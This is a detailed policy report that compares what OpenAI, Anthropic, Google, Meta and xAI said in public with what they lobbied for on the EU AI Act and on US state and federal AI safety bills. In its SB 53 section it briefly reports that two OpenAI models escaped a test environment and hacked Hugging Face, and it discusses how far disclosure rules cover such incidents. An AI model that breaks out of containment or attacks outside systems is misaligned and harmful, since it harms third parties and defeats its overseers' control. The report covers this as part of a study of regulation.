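- **Safety updates.** A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system would require a new conformity assessment, meaning a check that the system meets the act's requirements. OpenAI wanted to exclude changes that made a system safer, provided that developers reversed any that turned out to be harmful.
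- **Schools and jobs.** OpenAI wanted the high-risk categories to cover only systems with a material effect on someone's opportunities. Deciding who gets a job would count, but helping to write the job description would not.

OpenAI's first request addressed a real flaw: providers would have had an incentive not to look for misuse, because they would lose the exemption if they found reasons to expect it. OpenAI's fix would have removed that incentive, but it would also have let a company avoid the high-risk rules by taking measures that the draft described only as "reasonable".

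Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, reviewed the paper for TIME and summed it up as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and then refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum. The complaint is a little unfair to the misuse proposal, which would have written two of OpenAI's own practices into the law, but it better describes the paper as a whole, because OpenAI offered those practices as a way to avoid much heavier duties.

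In October 2022 the US government gave the EU a reasonable argument for sparing companies like OpenAI from obligations under the AI Act. It said that providers of general-purpose AI "may have limited visibility" into how customers use their systems, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). But OpenAI had more visibility than most providers. It explained in the white paper that customers reached GPT-3 through its own servers, which let the company review who signed up and catch repeated abuse.

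### Did OpenAI get what it asked for?

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Perrigo reported that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text". But that text was the position the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, and the act didn't become law until 2024.

The Parliament's version suited OpenAI. It left out the clause on realistic generated content and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Leufer said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Providers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data, had to meet a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making these models a separate category.

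The 2024 law is a more mixed result:

| What OpenAI asked for | What the 2024 law contains |
|---|---|
| An easier exemption for providers that rule out high-risk uses | No such exemption. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, with a few exceptions for open-source models, and the most powerful models carry extra ones |
| No high-risk label for realistic generated content | No such label. Labelling rules apply instead |
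| No new assessment after safety updates | No general exemption for safety updates. Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment don't trigger a new one |
| Narrower categories for education and employment | An exemption for some systems that only assist or prepare human decisions |

OpenAI got what it asked for on generated content and most of what it asked for on schools and jobs. Its general-purpose models avoided the high-risk label but are still regulated. OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, acknowledges one of the resulting duties, to publish summaries of its models' training data.

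Where the law matches OpenAI's request, OpenAI did not necessarily cause the match. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use, and the US government wanted something similar. The Commission had defined risk by context of use in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI's first meeting in Brussels, so OpenAI was partly asking lawmakers to keep the original design.

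The Council's behaviour also suggests that OpenAI did not have a large influence. Its officials received the white paper in September 2022, but the position the Council adopted that December still contained the exception for misuse that OpenAI wanted to delete. The final law also doesn't use the wording OpenAI proposed for the employment category. The draft covered AI for "advertising vacancies", whereas the law covers AI that places "targeted job advertisements", which probably solves OpenAI's problem with job descriptions.

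ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). ChatGPT probably shaped the 2023 negotiations at least as much as the seven-page paper about GPT-3 did.

OpenAI was most likely one of several parties asking for similar changes, and the smallest of the companies among them. An email or a marked-up draft showing that an official took a change from the white paper would be better evidence of its influence.

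OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. An invitation from policymakers would make the paper's existence less suspicious, but it would not affect whether the requests in the paper were consistent with what the company was telling the public.

### Altman's call for licensing

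On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate in favour of a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". Five weeks later TIME published the white paper in a story that focused on how it contrasted with his testimony.

A public copy of the white paper carries a Commission registration stamp of 11 May 2023, but OpenAI had sent the paper eight months earlier, before it released ChatGPT. The stamp is dated five days before the testimony, so taking it for the date of writing would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was asking for looser rules in Brussels in the same week that it asked for stricter ones in Washington.

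The two positions also concern different systems. Altman wanted licences for the most powerful models, and by May 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4, which was far more capable than GPT-3. Someone could consistently believe that governments should license the most advanced models and that GPT-3 was not high-risk. So the two positions don't directly conflict over one rule, as those in the invented Larkfield case do.

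A licence that an agency can withdraw is stricter than the high-risk label OpenAI was trying to avoid, but no legislature was close to passing the licensing rule Altman endorsed, while the AI Act was well on its way. That same month Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. By then he was openly saying that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the act. OpenAI's conduct once Congress began drafting federal rules is better evidence of whether it meant what it said about licensing.

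### The code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright.

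Signing the code is weak evidence that a company supports regulation, since the act binds these companies anyway and the code gives them a fairly convenient way to comply. Google signed while warning that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, which was consistent with its public statements but didn't free it from the act. xAI's choice is the most informative for safety legislation, because it accepted the chapter on severe risks and turned down the other two.

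### Delaying the act

Euronews (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Commission was not considering a pause in applying the AI rules. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, and the part that amends the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry. So more than four years after OpenAI asked Brussels to keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk category, the rules for that category still don't apply. But the amendments also banned two more uses of AI and rolled back nothing already in force, as the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) points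 out.

LobbyControl quotes a paper that Meta wrote for Ireland's 2026 presidency of the Council. In it, Meta complained that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a "pause on the implementation of the pipeline of digital laws". The paper is unusually clear evidence of what Meta asked for, and it fits the company's refusal to sign the code.

Google's position is harder to establish. The Financial Times counted 22 Google meetings on the omnibus, but the package also covers data protection, including the use of personal data to train AI models, so some or all of those meetings may not have been about safety.

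Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the omnibus with industry position papers and attributes much of it to technology companies. This inference has the same weakness as the one about OpenAI's white paper. For example, Google wanted companies to be able to refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right of access, a change the German government had sought.

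OpenAI's entry in the German Bundestag's Lobbyregister, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), gives two aims. One is "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany, which is a vague goal. The other is the creation of a German AI safety institute, a specific request for more government work on safety. OpenAI reported spending between €180,001 and €190,000 on lobbying in Germany in 2025, and named six lobbyists whose combined time equalled a quarter of one full-time job.

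As of May 2026, Meta declared lobbying spending of more than €10 million a year in the EU register and Microsoft declared €7 million, according to LobbyControl. For Google, Andersen gives €5.5 million to €6 million and Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, gives €4.5 million, although both were reporting on the same Financial Times analysis. LobbyControl found that Google's declared spending had risen by €1 million in a year, so the lower figure may be the previous year's.

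None of the three gives an EU figure for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But Kitson lists OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside Apple, Meta and Microsoft, among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026.

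## State bills: letters, amendments and filings in California, New York and Illinois

Outsiders can often find out what a company wanted from a US state bill without filing an access-to-documents request. Companies write to the committee considering the bill, and many of their letters become public. The legislature also publishes every version of the bill, so readers can compare the requests in those letters with the changes to the text.

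### How to trace a bill

The California legislature's website lets anyone compare two versions of a bill and see what lawmakers added or deleted. Before a hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that explains the bill and lists the organisations that have registered support or opposition. But a company can stay off this list by letting a trade association oppose the bill, or by negotiating with the bill's author without taking a formal position.

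Position letters are more informative, and they usually identify the version of the bill they address. In March 2024, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) opposed SB 1047 "as amended March 20, 2024". Another coalition opposed it "as amended April 30, 2024" in a letter that the software trade group SIIA (2024) published in May. Both coalitions objected that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. Quoting such a letter about a later version can mislead, because lawmakers may have removed the disputed clause. The most useful letters are headed "support if amended", since the sender has to list the changes it wants.

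A company that employs lobbyists in California reports every quarter to the Secretary of State which bills they worked on and how much it spent in total. As with federal reports, the filing doesn't show which side the company took or how much it spent on each bill. But it can show that a company lobbied on a bill even if no committee analysis mentions the company. Illinois also has a simpler record, the witness slip, which anyone can file before a hearing to support or oppose a bill.

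The last step is to set each request beside the next version of the text and check which came first.

### SB 1047: what Anthropic asked for and got

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). By July it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The bill required developers to have a safety protocol, a shutdown capability, and tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance that developers had to consider.

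On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a seven-page "support if amended" letter. The company wrote that it did not think the private sector had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but could not support the bill as it stood. It wanted to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Each developer would decide what went in its safety protocol and publish it. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

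The committee amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". This letter is the source for most of the results below. The information on the change to criminal penalties is from a news report, *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly*.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the August version contained |
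|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm only for lacking or ignoring a protocol, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Much narrower powers, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
| No Frontier Model Division | No division, but an existing agency took over some of its powers and could set binding requirements for auditors |
| Liability that depends partly on the quality of the protocol | A link between the two |
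| No criminal penalties or references to perjury | Civil penalties in place of potential criminal ones |
| No duty on cloud providers to check the identity of large customers | The duty remained |
| 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | No change that met Anthropic's objection |
| Narrower whistleblower protections | No change that met Anthropic's objection |

The evidence of influence is much stronger here than for OpenAI's white paper in Brussels. Anthropic sent specific requests to the committee that amended the bill about three weeks later. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also said publicly that he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals. Other opponents had attacked some of the same provisions, so the amendments can't be attributed to Anthropic alone.

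Whether the amendments made the bill worse depends on how well liability deters carelessness. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state agency might order the wrong ones. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product. But a lawsuit after a catastrophe can only recover what the developer has. If the damage exceeds what the company could pay, liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and the amendments would have removed most of the state's power to step in beforehand.

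Anthropic had promised to support SB 1047 only if the legislature made every change it requested. After getting about half, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this". It did not ask him to sign. Calling Anthropic a supporter or an opponent of the bill is therefore incomplete.

### SB 1047: OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day, 21 August, to oppose the amended bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are national security matters "best managed by the federal government". He added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that companies might leave California. He also wanted the federal government to decide whether to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the question involved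 investment rules and export controls.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a release from his office, Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision" of the bill. That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to having state agencies enforce safety protocols. But Kwon never argued that any of the duties on developers was too heavy or badly written. Wiener also pointed out that the bill mostly asked companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised.

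OpenAI would have made a stronger case for waiting for federal law if it had named a federal bill with requirements like the state bill's. Kwon listed three federal bills that the company supported, which would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, set up a national research resource and paid for AI education. As Kwon described them, none required a frontier developer to test a model or publish anything about its risks. Kwon did not mention the federal licensing agency that Altman had recommended to the Senate fifteen months earlier. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but told Newsom that Congress would probably not act in time.

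Google also opposed SB 1047. Alice Friend, its head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta was mainly concerned about open models. A developer can't recall a model once others have copied it, so sharing liability for later misuse is a bigger worry for a company that gives its models away.

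Some opponents made claims that were wrong. Critics at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, said that developers could go to prison for releasing a model that caused harm. Wiener called this "false and absurd". The bill did contain criminal provisions until August, but Anthropic's request to delete references to perjury suggests that they concerned lying to the state.

The business coalition still opposed the bill after the amendments. In a floor alert that August, CalChamber's *Vote “No” on SB 1047* (2024), it told Assembly members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. The coalition was therefore opposed to this kind of law, whatever it had said about particular clauses.

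Elon Musk backed SB 1047, writing in late August that California should probably pass it, although it was a tough call. His company xAI was training large models and would probably have had to comply. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account sympathetic to the bill, gives some of the credit for Musk's support to Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advised xAI. Employees of several frontier developers also supported the bill, some of them against their employer's position.

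Newsom's veto gave OpenAI and Google the outcome they wanted, and Google publicly thanked him, according to The Verge's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed*. But his stated reasons differed from OpenAI's. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, and his complaint about smaller models suggested a broader law than SB 1047. The lobbying may still have persuaded him to veto the bill, since he didn't have to list everything that influenced his decision.

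### SB 53: a narrower bill and a quieter fight

After the veto, Newsom asked academics and other experts for advice. They recommended much of what he had just rejected but barely discussed legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which centered on disclosure. In July 2025, he sent letters to Google, Meta and OpenAI asking for their views. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) found that most companies stayed publicly neutral, while Transformer reported that technology companies were "quietly pushing back". Both can be true, since a company can ask for changes without registering opposition.

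SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic had proposed for SB 1047, but without the liability. It lets developers decide what the framework contains and normally gives them 15 days to report an incident, the deadline Anthropic had asked for. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower clauses. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible, because the governor's experts had also recommended disclosure.

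Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The company preferred federal rules but said AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a little awkward because the bill leaves out liability. In 2024, Anthropic had warned Newsom that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and it had called for stronger incentives as well. SB 53 does have a civil penalty for companies that don't comply (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), but a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. Anthropic could reasonably back a disclosure law without liability when liability had no chance of passing. Even so, its endorsement is evidence that it supports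 a disclosure law, and is little evidence of how much it would still do to get liability.

OpenAI asked for more. In a letter to Newsom that did not mention SB 53 by name, it argued that California should treat companies as compliant with the state's safety rules if they met federal or European standards, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Its stated aim was to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies". OpenAI had already decided to sign the EU's code of practice, so under this proposal it could have met California's rules at almost no extra cost.

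However, accepting the European code as a substitute for SB 53 would have cut much of the public disclosure that was the point of the bill. Under the code, developers send their full safety frameworks to the European Commission and publish only a summary, where one is needed. SB 53 requires them to publish the framework itself, with some redactions.

The final law gives OpenAI a small part of what it wanted, since a federal standard can replace California's rules on incident reporting, though European rules cannot. A late amendment limited the heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which helped smaller competitors more than it helped OpenAI.

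### The RAISE Act: changes after the vote

Much of the bargaining over New York's RAISE Act took place after the legislature had voted, since Governor Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The bill that passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act omits this ban and lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

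The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, which was removed after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that New York still requires one audit, but it was probably describing the earlier version of the bill, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found no audit requirement in New York.

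It is harder to establish who asked for the changes. Curi reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) that OpenAI had "successfully influenced" the New York and California laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, also claimed success in both states. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their results, and neither account connects OpenAI to the audit clause or the ban on unsafe releases.

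Lobbyists in New York report every two months which bills they worked on, whom they lobbied and how much their clients paid them. For the RAISE Act, the most important reports cover July to December 2025. The legislature had already passed the bill, so a company that lobbied the governor's office on it in those months was probably trying to change it or get it vetoed. The filings don't include the wording a company proposed. That would be in a letter or marked-up draft, which might be available through a request under the state's freedom of information law.

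Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, later ran for Congress and became the first target of a super PAC backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

### Did OpenAI back a shield from liability in Illinois?

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois Senate Bill 3444 in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company supported the bill's approach.

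The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability only when its model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection covered cases in which AI helped someone make or use a nuclear or biological weapon. To qualify, the developer had to have published a safety plan and must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". Recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that had a plan but was careless would still have been protected.

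OpenAI's stated reason was that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. It is hard to see how the liability clause would reduce that risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Munis also found no way to enforce the safety plan.

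Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which fits its position on SB 1047. Instead, the company supported SB 3261, which combined a published safety plan and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children.

OpenAI's request is harder to reconcile with Kwon's letter. In 2024 the company had argued that weapons of mass destruction were a federal matter, but it now wanted a state to decide who would pay when AI helped someone use one. OpenAI had also rejected Wiener's argument that SB 1047 was needed because Congress had not acted. It could now make the same argument for its own request, and its spokesperson did say that the company would work with states in the meantime.

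Illinois enacted a very different bill, SB 315, which follows California's law but adds an annual independent audit of whether large developers comply, starting in 2028. The rest of the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, WTTW News reported, while the trade association TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

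OpenAI's support for SB 315 is evidence against the idea that it wanted state laws only when they protected it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told WTTW News that its audits check only whether a company follows its own framework. A developer could therefore pass an audit even if its framework left its model dangerous.

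### OpenAI changes its mind about the states

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was calling its new approach "reverse federalism", in which large states would pass similar laws and so create a national standard without Congress. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that those laws should include published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Two years earlier Kwon had suggested that states limit themselves to subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

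Lehane still warned against a patchwork of state laws and against states taking on "significant national security risks" or highly technical reviews. OpenAI no longer objects to state disclosure laws, but it still objects to states judging for themselves whether a model is safe. The change also suits the company commercially, since complying with three similar laws costs less than complying with three different ones.

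In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models still in training or evaluation and making developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In July two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule.

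The proposed definition was narrow, covering conduct that could get past a third party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". A model that broke out of its test environment and took over outside computers without exposing confidential information might not count. OpenAI published its request on 21 August, ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills, which left little chance of a change that year. A better test of its commitment will be whether it supports a broader definition when lawmakers have time to write one.

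Constantin says OpenAI "once fought" SB 53. The 2025 letter to Newsom supports a milder description, because OpenAI tried to get other rules accepted in place of California's but did not openly ask for a veto.

OpenAI has since hired three people for state policy, Curi reported in September. Jessica Schumer, who ran Amazon's public policy work in New York, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, covers the Southeast, and Thomas MacLellan works on state cyber defence. The company backed four more California bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

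Another of the four, SB 1119, concerned children who use companion chatbots. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) "strongly supports" the bill. The letter is clear evidence of the company's position on the final text, but a reader would need the earlier versions to learn whether OpenAI had first asked for anything to be removed.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that Google was helping states draft chatbot rules while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. A company that gets such an exemption can honestly endorse the finished bill. This is a good reason to check whether the definition of "chatbot" in similar bills changed between versions in a way that excludes an endorsing company's own product.

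## Federal law: preemption, the leaked Anthropic bill and the calls to slow down

Congress could override much of the state legislation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google bargained over in California, New York and Illinois, so a company's position on preemption can matter more than its position on any single state bill. A developer that supported SB 53 would have given up nothing if it then persuaded Congress to replace that law with something weaker.

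### When preemption weakens safety law

Whether preemption weakens safety law depends on what replaces the state rules. Abiri notes that the House passed a ten-year moratorium on 22 May 2025. The moratorium would not have put any rules in place of the state ones. California and New York had not yet enacted their frontier safety laws, and it would probably have blocked both.

A federal law could also be stricter than the state laws it displaced. If Congress overrode SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law but required every frontier developer to pass an independent audit before releasing a model, developers would face a tougher rule than under any of the three.

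A federal law that copied SB 53 word for word and barred states from going further would be a harder case. People outside California would gain little, because anyone can already read the safety frameworks that developers publish to comply with California's law. Illinois would lose the annual audits that it plans to start in 2028. States also couldn't respond to the next serious incident with a tougher law, so it would matter a great deal whether a federal agency could update the rules without waiting for Congress.

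Congress can avoid most of these problems by setting a minimum standard that states may exceed (a "floor") instead of a maximum (a "ceiling"). Developers have a reason to prefer a ceiling, because a floor would still let each of the fifty states pass stricter laws.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI proposed giving companies relief from state AI rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google, in its submission, asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. Both companies backed their requests with the argument about international competition that Abiri criticises.

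OpenAI's proposed trade would have weakened safety law by replacing rules that bind every developer with cooperation that a developer could refuse. Altman took a similar position in May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release models would be disastrous for American leadership. Two years earlier, he had recommended a licensing agency to another Senate panel. He changed his position publicly, and when the federal government asked what rules OpenAI wanted, the company's request matched his new position and did not include licensing.

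Bloomberg Government's report on the Senate vote said that Meta and Microsoft wanted the moratorium. This is weaker evidence than a letter because it doesn't show which version of the moratorium either company would have accepted, or whether either had proposed any federal rules in return.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times on 5 June 2025 that Congress should pass transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Amodei sympathized with complaints about inconsistent state laws but called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Without a federal plan, he wrote, a moratorium would give the country "the worst of both worlds". The rules he proposed would have required developers of the most capable models to publish how they test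 for risks and what they do before a release.

The administration published the Action Plan in July, after the Senate had struck out the moratorium. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that transparency rules would ideally come from "a single national standard", but still opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government didn't. So Anthropic objected only to preemption without a federal law to replace state laws, which left open how strong that federal law would have to be.

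Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill late in 2025, and Trump issued his executive order that December. The order is harder to trace to particular companies than a bill, because no committee held hearings on it or collected letters of support and opposition.

### Two company proposals in June 2026

The White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own proposals in June, eight days apart.

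In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, called OpenAI's proposal one of the first comprehensive frameworks that any frontier developer had put to policymakers. But it found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, risk thresholds and outside assessors on which the rest of the plan relied. Preemption can begin on the day a law is signed, while officials may need years to set up a testing system, so developers could spend those years without state rules or working federal ones.

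Anthropic's proposal, published on 10 June, went well beyond the transparency rules it had favoured a year earlier. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible" until models such as Claude Mythos Preview made the risks to cybersecurity undeniable. Anthropic (2026) proposed that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Congress should override only state rules on the specific functions it had taken over, and courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. Trump, by contrast, was asking Congress for a law that would supersede state rules, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

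| Company | Position on overriding state AI laws | Record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In favour in 2025 and June 2026. By the summer of 2026 it also backed matching laws in large states | Action Plan submission; Institute for Security and Technology; Lehane |
| Google | In favour, for laws affecting frontier models | Action Plan submission |
| Meta | In favour of the 2025 moratorium | Bloomberg Government |
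| Microsoft | In favour of the 2025 moratorium | Bloomberg Government |
| Anthropic | Against the moratorium. In favour of narrow preemption by a strong federal law | CryptoSlate; Anthropic |
| xAI | No clear position | – |

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" can be consistent with its June proposal. A company that mainly wants one set of rules could ask Congress for it and, while Congress is deadlocked, ask the large states to copy one another's laws.

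### What was in Anthropic's draft bill

On Friday 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A draft bill is about the best evidence an outsider can get of what a company is asking Congress for, because it contains the exact wording the company proposed.

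The leaked Anthropic bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

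Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

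Longtime campaigners for safety legislation objected to the draft, and several compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out most of the complaints.

The draft had no standards or licences for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This is a serious problem when the company being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator. The 72-hour duty to report doesn't solve it, because an evaluator who looks less closely will find less to report.

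The court clause attracted the angriest reaction. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might well consider that anyway, since the government could obtain an order only by showing an imminent catastrophe. But the developer's lawyers could still argue against an order by citing a clause that lists only the harms of blocking the model.

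Hashim found the preemption provisions in Anthropic's draft mostly similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, which would also displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law.

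Finally, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time". This objection is especially hard for Anthropic to answer, because the company bases its case for urgent legislation on how quickly AI is changing.

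Hashim also credited the draft with better provisions on developers' security than the FRONTIER Act, and with covering containment failures and the automation of AI research.

### Did the draft contradict Anthropic's public position?

Anthropic had published its framework only four months earlier, so the two can be compared clause by clause.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
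|---|---|---|
| When to override state law | Only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state frontier laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
| Evaluators | Published standards and possible licensing; ratings and random assignment suggested | Evaluators certify themselves and register with Commerce |
| Grounds for blocking a model | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk above fixed levels of death, injury or damage |
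| Who decides | Several options, including an agency or a court | A federal court, without deference to Commerce |
| Later changes | An agency reviews at least yearly which developers are covered, and could make wider rules | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Requiring Commerce to go to court was consistent with the framework, which listed that as one way to prevent abuse of the power to block models. The grounds for blocking a model changed more. Under the framework, an agency could act if a developer had skipped the evaluation or hadn't given the evaluator enough time or access. Under the draft, a developer that did the same could keep its model on the market unless Commerce proved that a catastrophe was imminent, which a poor evaluation would make harder.

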